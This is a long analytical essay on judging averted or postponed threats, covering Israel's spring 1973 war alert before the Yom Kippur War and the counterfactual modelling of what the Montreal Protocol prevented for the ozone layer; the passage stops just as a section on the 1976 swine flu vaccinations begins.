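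Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula and Syria wanted the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. A ceasefire had kept the Suez Canal fairly quiet since August 1970, but there was no peace agreement. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had declared 1971 the year of decision between war and peace, but the year brought neither. In July 1972 he sent home the Soviet military advisers his army had relied on. Israel held its side of the canal with a small regular army and counted on reservists to do much of the fighting in a war. They were civilians with jobs, so calling them up was slow and expensive, and it helped only if the warning came early enough.

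### The warnings of April and May

Israel had already had a scare that winter. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported in November that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Major General Eli Zeira, who had become head of military intelligence only that autumn, told Prime Minister Golda Meir and her advisers that the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal was "close to zero". Meir was less sure, and said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Over the next few weeks the Israelis learned that Sadat had dropped the idea for the time being.

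The reports that arrived in April 1973 were more alarming. Ginor and Remez, in *We Will be Two Ismails*, name Ashraf Marwan as one of the sources. Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and a confidant of Sadat, was passing information to the Mossad. American intelligence officers were receiving similar reports. On 20 April, CIA director Schlesinger wrote in *Egyptian Military Intentions* (1973) that Sadat was talking more seriously and more often about breaking the ceasefire. In one report, Sadat argued that fighting had to begin within the next few months, because only fighting would make other countries step in and get Egypt better terms than Israel was offering.

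Gelber (2013) notes in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* that Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt in April 1973. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go back to war until it could strike inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt, two assumptions Israelis later called "the conception". In Gelber's view, the new aircraft gave Egypt the ability to strike inside Israel, so Israel could no longer use the conception to rule out a war.

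*The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2024) quotes the minutes of a General Staff meeting on 16 April, where a speaker who was probably Zeira said that the Soviet Union opposed a war but that the Egyptians would fight anyway if they decided to. Meir and her advisers discussed the warnings at her residence on 18 April. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, moved to prepare the army for war under the name Blue-White. Zeira disagreed. He said the Arabs would not go to war because they knew they were not ready, according to *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (Rabinovich, 2025).

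He took the same line when the government met on 24 April. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*, he told ministers about warnings of a simultaneous air and ground attack within the next month, but he still thought Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May. He argued that the Egyptians knew they would lose and were making threats so that the world would think they wanted a war. In the minutes that Shalom quotes, he added that the Soviet Union kept telling the Arabs a war would be a disaster. Meir distrusted this kind of argument because, she said, Israel's neighbours did not always act logically, and a war that made no sense would still be a war.

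Accounts differ on what Blue-White consisted of. Rabinovich calls it a redeployment. Gelber describes long General Staff discussions and a revision of war plans down to division level, which ended with the government ordering the army to be ready for war at the end of the summer. The usual Israeli account adds a partial call-up of reservists. Ginor and Remez call the alert costly. Dayan is reported to have said that such a mobilisation cost ten million dollars, but the public heard of that remark from Sadat.

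In May the Americans were unsure how to interpret Arab military activity. In the CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), dated 5 May, analysts wrote that none of the recent Arab military moves meant much individually but that together they suggested a pattern. Ten days later Harold Saunders of the National Security Council staff told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, in *WSAG Meeting on Mid East Tensions* (1973) that officials did not regard Egypt's mock air raids and civil defence exercises as practical steps towards war. The CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), an estimate of 17 May, treated Sadat's threats as an attempt to make Washington put pressure on Israel, but added that the threats could get out of control over time.

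State Department analysts were bolder, calling war by autumn a "better than even bet" in a memo from the same month (National Security Archive, 2013). Their forecast proved right, but it was for a later date than the attack expected in mid-May. Mid-May passed quietly, and the Egyptian army stood down.

### Why no attack came

Historians and participants have given at least five explanations. The last is about what Israel's leaders believed and the others are about Egypt, so they do not all answer the same question. It helps to set out what evidence to expect if each were true.

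| Explanation | Evidence to expect if it is right | What the spring warning would then be |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's preparations deterred Egypt | An Egyptian order to attack in May, cancelled because of what Israel was doing | An averted threat |
| Syria asked for more time | An agreed attack in May, then a new date that depended on Syria's arms deliveries | A postponed threat |
| The Soviet Union held Egypt back until a summit with the United States in June | Soviet pressure on Sadat, and an Egyptian plan to attack after the summit | A postponed threat |
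| Egypt was bluffing in order to mislead Israel | Conspicuous preparations with no order to attack behind them | A false alarm that Egypt caused on purpose |
| Israel's leaders never expected war that spring | Minutes in which nobody treats war as imminent, and another reason for the reserve call-up | A warning whose truth the minutes cannot settle |

Gelber describes deterrence as the commonly accepted explanation in Israel and the West for why Egypt did not attack in spring 1973, and he wrote his article to refute it. The main support for this explanation is that Egypt stood down after Israel prepared, but that sequence does not show that Israel's preparations were the cause. Gelber read Egyptian memoirs about the planning of the war and concluded that they contradict the deterrence explanation.

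The events of the previous winter are awkward for it too. Sadat had reportedly ordered his army to open fire in December and then drew back, although the Israeli government had shown no sign of panic and apparently did nothing on the scale of Blue-White. So he could evidently change his mind without much help from Israel. (The comparison is a rough one, because the December plan was to begin with shooting across the canal and prepare for something bigger later.)

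Rabinovich holds that Sadat intended to attack in May but postponed the attack because the Syrian president, Hafez Assad, asked him to wait. The Soviet Union had agreed to supply Assad with anti-aircraft missiles, tanks and other advanced weapons, and the Syrian army needed a few months to absorb them.

Some of this fits Sadat's own account. In his memoirs, published in French as *À la recherche d'une identité* (1978), Sadat writes that Assad visited him secretly in April 1973. The Egyptian army's director of operations showed the two presidents a handwritten list of three periods that would suit an attack that year: some days in May, a stretch of August and September, and October. Sadat says October was the best, especially because conditions on the Syrian front would be bad from November until early spring.

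The list shows that May was a real option, but not that anyone had chosen it, and other details in the memoirs suggest that nobody had. Sadat and Assad had agreed not to go to war before a final meeting of their joint military council. The council met in Alexandria in August and finished the war plan, and the two presidents fixed the date of 6 October at the end of that month. If the two armies were still finishing their joint plan in August, it is hard to believe that they were a few weeks from carrying it out in April. Rabinovich could answer that the May attack would have been simpler, or that planning ran on into August because of Assad's request. Either is possible, but it would take an Egyptian or Syrian document to support the claim of a firm decision in May.

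Rabinovich also says that Zeira was right in the spring for the wrong reasons, which seems a little harsh. Zeira had said that the Arabs would not attack because they knew they were not ready, and in Rabinovich's own account there was no attack because Syria was not ready. Zeira missed that the Arabs could become ready, and that the shipments that would make them ready were already on the way.

Kissinger took credit for getting the Soviets to make Sadat hold off until after Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in California in June. Ginor and Remez reject this, arguing that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October for their joint offensive, so Moscow had no earlier attack to delay. They write that while Sadat's envoy Hafez Ismail was impressing Kissinger with peace proposals in Washington, Egypt's war minister, Ahmed Ismail, was travelling between Moscow and Damascus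 to coordinate war plans and weapons.

If they are right, the Soviet Union was helping to prepare the war that Kissinger thought it was restraining. But they are hard to reconcile with Sadat's account, in which he and Assad chose the date in late August. Perhaps Egypt and Syria had agreed on the season by spring and the day by August. Kissinger's version is also open to question, because Sadat had just expelled the Soviet advisers, and even the cautious speaker at the Israeli General Staff in April doubted that Moscow could stop him. Brezhnev did tell Nixon at the summit that he was categorically opposed to a new war, but he could have said that whether or not he was arming one side.

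Sadat gives a simpler explanation elsewhere in his memoirs. He says that he never meant to attack in May and that the press campaign and civil defence measures of that spring were designed to trick Israel into mobilising for nothing. The American papers give this some support, because Saunders had noticed the same mock air raids and judged that there was little behind them.

But Egypt would have staged the same drills if it had only wanted to frighten Washington into putting pressure on Israel, which is how the CIA interpreted them at the time. Sadat published his version after the war, when it was much more flattering to present a string of abandoned dates as a cunning plan than as hesitation. His version is also hard to reconcile with an Egyptian account of the deception effort, Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*. According to that account, Sadat's instructions, which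 his officials began carrying out in October 1972, were to give the impression that Egypt had no intention of going to war in the foreseeable future. A conspicuous war scare in May would have undermined that impression. And if his planners had listed May as a good time to attack, the preparations that month were not purely for show.

Gelber's objection to the usual account goes further than the others, because he doubts that there was much of an alert. He bases this on the minutes of government meetings, General Staff meetings and consultations from the time. In his reading, nobody at these meetings thought war was imminent, and the measures they took were for the medium and long term and would have made no difference in May. He argues that the reservists came for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. That is plausible, since the parade was unusually large. All Israel News' *looking back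 at what led up to the Yom Kippur War* reports more than 400 tanks and heavy weapons in the 7 May parade, the first of its kind for five years.

Minutes are better evidence than memoirs of what people believed, because the speakers didn't yet know what would happen. But people may sound calmer in a recorded meeting than they feel, and Schlesinger wrote in early May that the Israelis were probably "more concerned than their intelligence assessments indicate". A defender can also deter an attack without intending to. An Egyptian officer who learned that Israel was calling up reservists might have taken it for readiness, even if they were only going to drive in a parade through Jerusalem. So the parade weakens the claim that Israel set out to deter an attack, but leaves open whether Israel discouraged one by accident. The Egyptian memoirs matter more than the Israeli minutes for that question.

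Most of this evidence fits the view that May was a date on Sadat's list which he never chose. Diplomacy also gave him a reason to wait. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, describes a secret channel between Sadat and Kissinger that opened on 25 February, when Hafez Ismail proposed that Egypt and the United States work out the principles of a peace agreement with Israel by September. Sadat was also preparing a limited war in case the offer failed, which Kipnis places in the second half of 1973. Having given diplomacy until September, Sadat had little to gain by attacking in May. However, Meir rejected the proposal within days, and it isn't clear how soon Sadat understood that it would fail.

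On this reading, the spring threat was postponed. Egypt did intend to go to war, but the warning had the wrong date, and Israel's preparations probably had little to do with the delay. This reading deserves moderate confidence, because historians still rely largely on memoirs for the Egyptian side, and a cancelled order found in an Egyptian archive would overturn it.

### What the quiet spring did to October

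The alert raised Zeira's standing. Rabinovich reports that insiders hailed him as the one general who had kept his cool, and that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analyses after that. This is a variation on the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones seemed false. Here, they also began to defer to the man who had discounted the threat.

Zeira deserved some credit for saying that war in May was unlikely, since none came. The mistake was to extend that credit to the autumn. That spring the government had ordered the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, which was almost exactly right. Anyone judging the forecasts in September should have given the people behind that order as much weight as Zeira, at least until the summer had passed.

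The signs of war in September were strong. King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew to Israel on the 25th to tell Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Rabinovich counts eleven war warnings that Israel had already received from foreign intelligence sources that month. Egypt announced a military exercise beside the canal for 1 to 7 October, and large convoys began arriving there every night. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* records that military intelligence still rated the likelihood of war as low 24 hours before it began.

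Accounts of the surprise often blame it on earlier false alarms. The Washington Institute, a think tank, notes that Israel had mobilised its reserves a few times for nothing and had heard Sadat announce more than one year of decision, and says that "this time Israel did not act." The most quoted evidence is a remark attributed to Dayan. Asked after the war why he had not mobilised, he is supposed to have said that Sadat had made him do it twice, at ten million dollars a time, so he didn't take the third time seriously.

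The remark comes secondhand from Sadat's memoirs, where he uses it to prove how well his deception worked, so it is poor evidence of Dayan's reasoning. The remark also conflicts with Gelber's reading of the minutes. If the spring reservists came for a parade, Dayan had not mobilised them because of Sadat, and he would have known that. Dayan may well have said something of the kind, but he would have said it afterwards, when he was under attack for the disaster and had good reason to claim that the other side had tricked him.

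People's actions in the last two days provide better evidence, though it is mixed. Elazar had not stopped listening to warnings, even though his preparations for war in the spring had made him look overcautious. He put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front lines. The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'* quotes him admitting that day that he had no conclusive signs of an attack, but also no proof that Egypt and Syria did not mean to attack.

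Marwan had been among those who warned of an attack in the spring, so if false alarms had ruined anyone's credibility, his should have been the first to suffer. Yet Meir believed him when he told the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, that war would start on 6 October. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes the meeting in her office that began at 8:05 that morning. Elazar wanted a large-scale call-up of the fighting reserves, while Dayan wanted only a partial one. Meir sided with Elazar because if there really was a war, Israel needed to be in the best possible position.

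Dayan is the better candidate. He was still arguing for a smaller mobilisation after Marwan, a good source, had put the chance of an attack that day at 99%. But other things explain his position just as well, and most of them predated the spring.

The most familiar explanation is the conception, military intelligence's belief that Egypt would not go to war until it met certain conditions. Zeira gave much the same estimate in December 1972, April 1973 and October, with much the same reasoning, so he didn't need a false alarm in the spring to persuade him. Historians disagree about how the belief survived. In the Jewish Virtual Library's account, Egypt never met the conditions, so analysts kept rating war unlikely. Gelber thinks the aircraft that arrived in April had already met the main one. If he is right, the analysts had a chance to give up the belief in the spring but returned to it by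 the autumn, perhaps partly because May passed quietly.

Shalom argues that the belief was much wider than a theory about aircraft. When Dayan spoke to senior security officials on 17 July, he talked mostly about other things, above all the new understanding between Washington and Moscow. He said that neither superpower wanted a war and that they would treat the Middle East like a trade dispute, with meetings and pressure, "not with shooting". People who believed that had little reason to expect an attack, whatever had happened in May.

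Dayan and Elazar also trusted the regular army to hold the line on its own. Mordechai Gazit, who had been director-general under Meir, thought this was the real reason they did not call up reserves in early October, and he explicitly preferred this explanation to the conception. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* reaches a similar view from recently released documents, arguing that Dayan and Elazar underestimated how much the regular army would struggle before the reserves arrived. Anyone that confident in the regular army would have seen little risk in guessing wrong about an attack.

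They also expected a clear warning. According to the official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, Zeira's repeated assurances led Meir and Dayan to count on at least two days' notice, enough to mobilise. It is sensible for a commander to wait if he believes better information is coming. But Marwan's message reached Israel only about ten hours before the shooting started. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses 1973 and Pearl Harbor as its two cases against plans that assume an unmistakable warning will come.

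Kipnis rejects most of this discussion. He argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders, and that they held back from mobilising and from striking first because of a political decision made long before. Kissinger had advised Israel never to give others grounds to accuse it of starting a war, and Meir certainly had that advice in mind on 6 October when she decided against an air strike. The advice is less convincing as an explanation for holding back the reserves, because she ordered a large call-up that same morning. When the siren sounded during the government meeting that afternoon, she said, "So they did surprise us, after all". Kipnis opens his article with her television address a few hours later, in which she told the country that Israel had not been surprised.

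The spring alert was probably a secondary cause of the October surprise. Its clearest effect was to make Zeira harder to contradict, which mattered because everyone else relied on his estimate when they decided to wait. The claim that the cost of Blue-White made Israel reluctant to mobilise again rests largely on one remark that Sadat reported. Without the alert, Israel's leaders would still have believed in the conception, trusted the regular army and been promised two days' notice.

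### When the attacker watches the precautions

In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, Handel (1977), an Israeli-born scholar of intelligence, summed up his pessimism about preventing surprise attacks in five paradoxes, two of which he drew from the Israeli case. In one of the five, a defender learns of a coming attack and mobilises, and the attacker sees this and decides to wait or gives up. The defender cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the mobilisation prevented an attack or answered a threat that was never there, and no reform of an intelligence service could remove this difficulty.

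This is a self-defeating prophecy in which an opponent reacts to the precaution, which explains why McCarthy's remark about successful warnings came from an intelligence officer. It also blurs the line between an averted threat and a postponed one. A frost is over once the homeowner's insulation has got the pipe through it, but an enemy that waits because an army has mobilised still has its tanks and its grievance. The mobilisation has then averted an attack in May but made the defender doubt the warning about October.

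Attackers often miss their planned dates for reasons unrelated to the defender. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* cites a study of 162 cases in which an attacker had set a date. About 51% of the attacks went ahead on schedule, 5% came early and 44% came late, most often because of the weather or administrative problems. A date that passes quietly is therefore weaker evidence against a planned attack than it seems. If an observer starts with a 50% belief that an enemy intends to attack, and real attackers let a date slip 44% of the time, one quiet date reasonably lowers that belief to about 31%. A second lowers it to about 16%, which still leaves a substantial risk of war.

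The right answer is probably higher. The three percentages add up to 100, so the study seems to have left out attacks that the planners called off. An attacker who waits whenever the defender mobilises will also postpone more often than one who worries only about the weather. If such an attacker waits four times out of five, two quiet dates lower a 50% chance only to 39%. A defender who mobilised both times should therefore have learned much less from the quiet than one who did nothing, but is likely to feel more foolish after paying for two mobilisations.

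Handel advised vulnerable countries to mobilise whenever they are in doubt, even at very high cost. Simple arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose a mobilisation costs ten million dollars, as in the remark attributed to Dayan, and being caught unprepared costs two billion, an invented figure. If mobilising would prevent the whole of that loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an attack is above half of one per cent.

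But the enemy can do this calculation too. By moving some troops and holding an air-raid drill, it can easily push the estimated chance of an attack above half of one per cent whenever it likes. Whether or not Sadat planned it that way in the spring, the method he described would work against a country that followed Handel's rule to the letter. Handel saw part of the danger. He warned armies not to relax during frequent mobilisations, and he wanted detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as troop concentrations, the behaviour of foreign advisers, and simultaneous mobilisation in more than one enemy country.

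The last of these was visible in early October, when the Egyptian and Syrian armies both stood at full strength on Israel's borders. But an enemy who knows the criteria can imitate them, or hide what they are supposed to reveal. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* reports that a later Israeli army investigation found that Egypt and Syria had understood how much weight Israel gave to Arab fear of defeat, and had supplied plenty of false information about how afraid they were. Handel's other recommendation, which is harder to exploit, was that an army should plan on having no warning and arrange its forces so that it can survive the first day anyway. That is expensive too, but the enemy can't make it more expensive by causing false alarms.

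The year 2000 repairs did not have this problem. An unrepaired date fault would occur at midnight on 31 December whether or not programmers were watching for it, whereas an adversary can delay an attack, disguise its location or choose a target that the defenders have overlooked. A proper repair removed the fault for good, and anyone who doubted that it had existed could test an unrepaired copy of the program. No such test can show what an adversary would have done in May if Israel had been unprepared, because the adversary faced a prepared Israel.

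In the message he sent from London on the eve of the war, Zamir suggested that Israel might avert it by making the plan of attack public, according to The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned*. Meir tried something similar the next morning, when she told the American ambassador that Egypt and Syria should know that Israel was aware of their plans. By then the attack was only hours away, and it went ahead. If she had been able to do this a week earlier and Sadat had stood his army down, Marwan's warning would have counted as his second failed prediction, and Zeira would have been right again.

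## The ozone treaty: a case where the avoided harm can be modelled

The reactions that destroy ozone run at the same speed whether or not anyone is preparing for them, whereas an enemy may call off an attack because it sees the defenders mobilise. Chemists can measure the speed of these reactions in a laboratory and work out what a given amount of pollution would do. But no one can measure how much pollution there would have been without the treaty, so even here part of the counterfactual is a guess.

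The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where a small amount of ozone gas absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

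### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are so stable. They don't burn, they aren't very poisonous, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock chlorine atoms off them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that each chlorine atom would then go round a loop:

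Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. It then loses that atom to a stray oxygen atom and can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

A faster process destroys ozone over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong wind, the polar vortex, traps air so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the harmless chlorine compounds back into forms that sunlight can split when it returns in spring. Chlorine monoxide (ClO) then builds up and its molecules join in pairs, which sunlight breaks apart, freeing the chlorine. Because this loop needs two molecules of chlorine monoxide at a time, doubling the amount makes it run about four times as fast.

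### The forecasts, and the hole that nobody forecast

Scientists in the 1970s expected the ozone layer to thin slowly over the whole globe. Their estimates changed as laboratories remeasured the chemical reactions. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979, at 5% to 9% in 1982 and at 2% to 4% in 1984. By 1984, it was reasonable to conclude from these estimates that the threat was less serious than it had seemed.

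The next year Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. (The Dobson unit measures all the ozone overhead, and 100 of them would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.) The models had missed this because they left out the cloud reactions. So the forecasters had underestimated the loss, not exaggerated it as their critics believed.

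Scientists argued for two years about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the ozone hole. In September 1987 a NASA research aircraft flew into it from southern Chile and recorded chlorine monoxide rising steeply at the edge, with ozone dropping where chlorine monoxide was high. Governments adopted the treaty in Montreal that month, before the scientists had published those measurements.

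Visible early damage is unusually good evidence of a threat. Chrysler's engineers had to move their clocks forward to see a date fault, and Israel never saw an attack in May, but the ozone hole was already there before any country signed the treaty. Early damage also makes belief in the threat harder to dislodge later. If such a hole is 20 times as likely when the threat is real (an invented figure), seeing it raises the observer's belief from 50% to 95%. If decades of quiet follow and the observer forgets about the treaty, wrongly assuming that a real threat had only a 10% chance of staying quiet, belief falls to 67%, compared with 9% without the early damage.

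The hole showed that the chemicals were doing harm, though, and not how much more harm they would go on to do.

### What governments agreed to

The 1987 text was fairly mild. It required industrialised countries to freeze their production and use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the century. It also froze production and use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Under those terms, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising, but more slowly.

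Most of the treaty's effect came from later changes to it. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs. These do not deplete ozone themselves but are powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, says that countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

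### Simulating the world without the treaty

No country can serve as an untreated comparison, because all countries share one atmosphere. Researchers instead use a chemistry-climate model, a program that divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how gases move between them, how they react, and how ozone loss changes temperature and wind. They run it once with the emissions the treaty allowed and once with emissions that keep growing. Only the first run can be checked against satellite and ground-station measurements, so confidence in the second depends on how well the first matches them.

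*State of the Climate in 2025*, an annual review from August 2026, compares ozone measurements with simulations from a group of models, after shifting every dataset to the same average over a reference period. This shift hides any error in the total amount of ozone, so the comparison tests only the changes over time, which are what matter for a counterfactual.

In the best-known simulation, published in *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3% a year without the treaty. In the simulation, 17% of the planet's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The real loss around 2020 was 2% or 3%. The simulated polar ozone holes last all year, and by 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

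The strangest result is that ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053 and then collapses to almost nothing within five years, because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Richard Stolarski, a pioneer of ozone chemistry and one of Newman's co-authors, had not expected the damage to go quite so far, and he warned that the exact quantities might be wrong. The tropical collapse deserves the least trust of these results, because the simulated atmosphere is by then very different from any in which scientists have tested the model.

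Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) added plants to the calculation in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*. Strong ultraviolet light slows plant growth, so without the treaty forests and soils would have absorbed less carbon dioxide. The team also assumed that CFC use would grow by 3% a year, according to UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*. By the end of this century, the air in their simulated world has an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which might add 0.5 to 1.0 degrees of warming. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* puts the total extra warming at 2.5 degrees.

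The range is wide because Young and colleagues tried several assumptions about how badly ultraviolet light harms plants. Young told the science magazine Eos that plants at the end of the simulation were taking up 15% as much carbon as in the world with the treaty. Nobody has grown a forest under that much ultraviolet light, so this figure depends on extrapolating far beyond experiments that used lower levels.

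Estimating how many skin cancers the treaty prevents requires another chain of assumptions. In *Skin cancer risks avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues (2013) used simulated ozone levels to model ultraviolet light at the ground, then applied the known relation between exposure and skin cancer. They estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases a year, or 14% of those that would otherwise occur. That implies roughly 14 million cases a year without the treaty and 12 million with it.

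An estimate like this has to assume how people would behave in the sun. If sunburn had come much faster, many people would have stayed indoors at midday or worn hats, and some of the cancers in the estimate would not have happened. Staying indoors would also have been a loss, but a count of cancers leaves it out. Cancer records can't settle whether the estimate is right, because skin cancers take decades to develop and holidays, tanning and better diagnosis have also changed the rates.

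### How much depends on 3% a year

Small differences in growth become very large over several decades. The multiples below are simple compound growth from 1987.

| Growth in emissions each year | Emissions in 2030, as a multiple of 1987 | Emissions in 2065, as a multiple of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 45 |

The 67% loss in 2065 therefore depends on industry releasing ten times as much as in 1987, even as the damage became obvious. The estimates for 2020 and 2030 are much more reliable.

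The assumed growth rate of 3% was about a third of the rate in the early 1970s. World production of the two main CFCs was roughly the same in 1986 as in 1974, which suggests a rate nearer zero, but the warnings had already begun to reduce demand during that period. Many Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans after 1974, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Production started growing again in the early 1980s as demand rose for refrigeration, foam and solvents. Whether the right rate is 3% or nearly zero depends partly on whether "without the treaty" also means without the warnings.

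Even with no growth at all, the danger would have increased, because CFCs last so long. In 1987 the air held about 430 parts per trillion of CFC-12, one of the two main kinds. Factories and leaking equipment were adding about 22 a year, and the gas lasts about a century. At that rate the level would have climbed towards 22 × 100 = 2,200, and after *t* years it would have been

2,200 − (2,200 − 430) × e^(−*t*/100)

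By 2065, that comes to about 1,390, more than three times the 1987 level. Even if the modellers exaggerated the growth, the stratosphere would still contain much more chlorine than it did when the hole first appeared.

To avoid that, industry would have had to abandon CFCs without a treaty. The spray cans show that this could happen where consumers had an easy substitute and could see what they were buying. But DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research into substitutes around 1980, when regulation began to look less likely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked possible. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although production was supposed to have ended everywhere by 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. If some manufacturers went back to a banned chemical when substitutes were already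 on sale, it is hard to believe that the whole industry would have given it up voluntarily before substitutes were available.

If governments had not acted in 1987, they would probably have acted later. Young, quoted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, hoped that people would never have reached the catastrophic world he simulated. A late treaty is a more realistic counterfactual than no treaty, and it would have meant a deeper ozone hole and a longer recovery, but much less damage than the 67% figure implies. The treaty very probably averted serious harm, but the 67% figure is better read as the consequence of an assumption than as a forecast of what people would have allowed.

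### The ozone layer in 2026

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, reported in September 2026 that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the smallest in recent decades. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The agency had titled its earlier announcement of the hole *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

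One small hole can't confirm a trend, and the next year's hole was large. On 4 November NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, announced that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It covered 9.6 million square miles on average at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States. Weather was the main reason. The atmospheric waves that usually disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September, so the vortex grew and a larger area became cold enough for rapid ozone loss.

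The level of ozone-depleting substances is a steadier measure of recovery than the size of the hole. WMO reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to where it was before the hole appeared. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if these substances were still at their peak. This estimate is also a counterfactual, but a modest one, because scientists have measured the atmosphere at both chlorine levels. Newman also sees the hole's later formation in the season in recent years as a sign of healing.

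This long record gives the ozone case an advantage over the year 2000 repairs and the Israeli alert, which each had one deadline and one outcome. The ozone damage grew as the chemicals built up and began to ease after they declined, over enough years for researchers to separate the chemicals' effect from that of the weather.

The recovery is far from complete. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries kept their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next assessment's executive summary as published and its full report as due at the end of 2026.

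Recovery may come later than those dates. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) identifies emissions from these exempt uses as a cause of delay. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

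### "Exaggerated" after all

Some people still remember the ozone warnings as a false alarm, despite this evidence. On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok described a critic of his paper on pandemic preparation who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as exaggerated predictions of a disaster that never happened. Tabarrok answered that the treaty was one of the reasons it never happened.

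In 2022 the American conservative commentator Matt Walsh made a similar argument to a much larger audience. He pointed out that people no longer talked about the ozone hole or acid rain, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about. This is weaker than the usual form of the mistake, because he inferred that there had been no danger only from the fact that people had stopped talking about it. The ozone hole still forms every year, and that autumn it covered nearly 9 million square miles.

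Some claims from that period were false. In the early 1990s, newspapers reported that the ozone hole was blinding sheep in southern Chile, but researchers who examined the animals found an ordinary eye infection. Critics who point to this story are right that it was false, but it was never part of the case for the treaty.

The early damage to the ozone layer kept scientists from forgetting this warning. The public had less reason to remember it, because almost nobody lives under the ozone hole and the ozone loss over most of the inhabited world has been too small to notice without instruments.

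## Two epidemics: the 1976 swine flu vaccinations and the 2020 lockdowns

Chlorine destroys ozone whatever people expect, but people who hear of an epidemic start avoiding one another, often before any government tells them to. This makes it much harder to work out what a disease would have done without official measures. The answer is still clear for 1976, when the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a flu that never spread. The dates alone show that the vaccine wasn't what stopped it. In 2020 most of Europe locked down against a coronavirus that still killed large numbers of people, and researchers disagree about how many more would have died without the lockdowns.

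### The flu at Fort Dix

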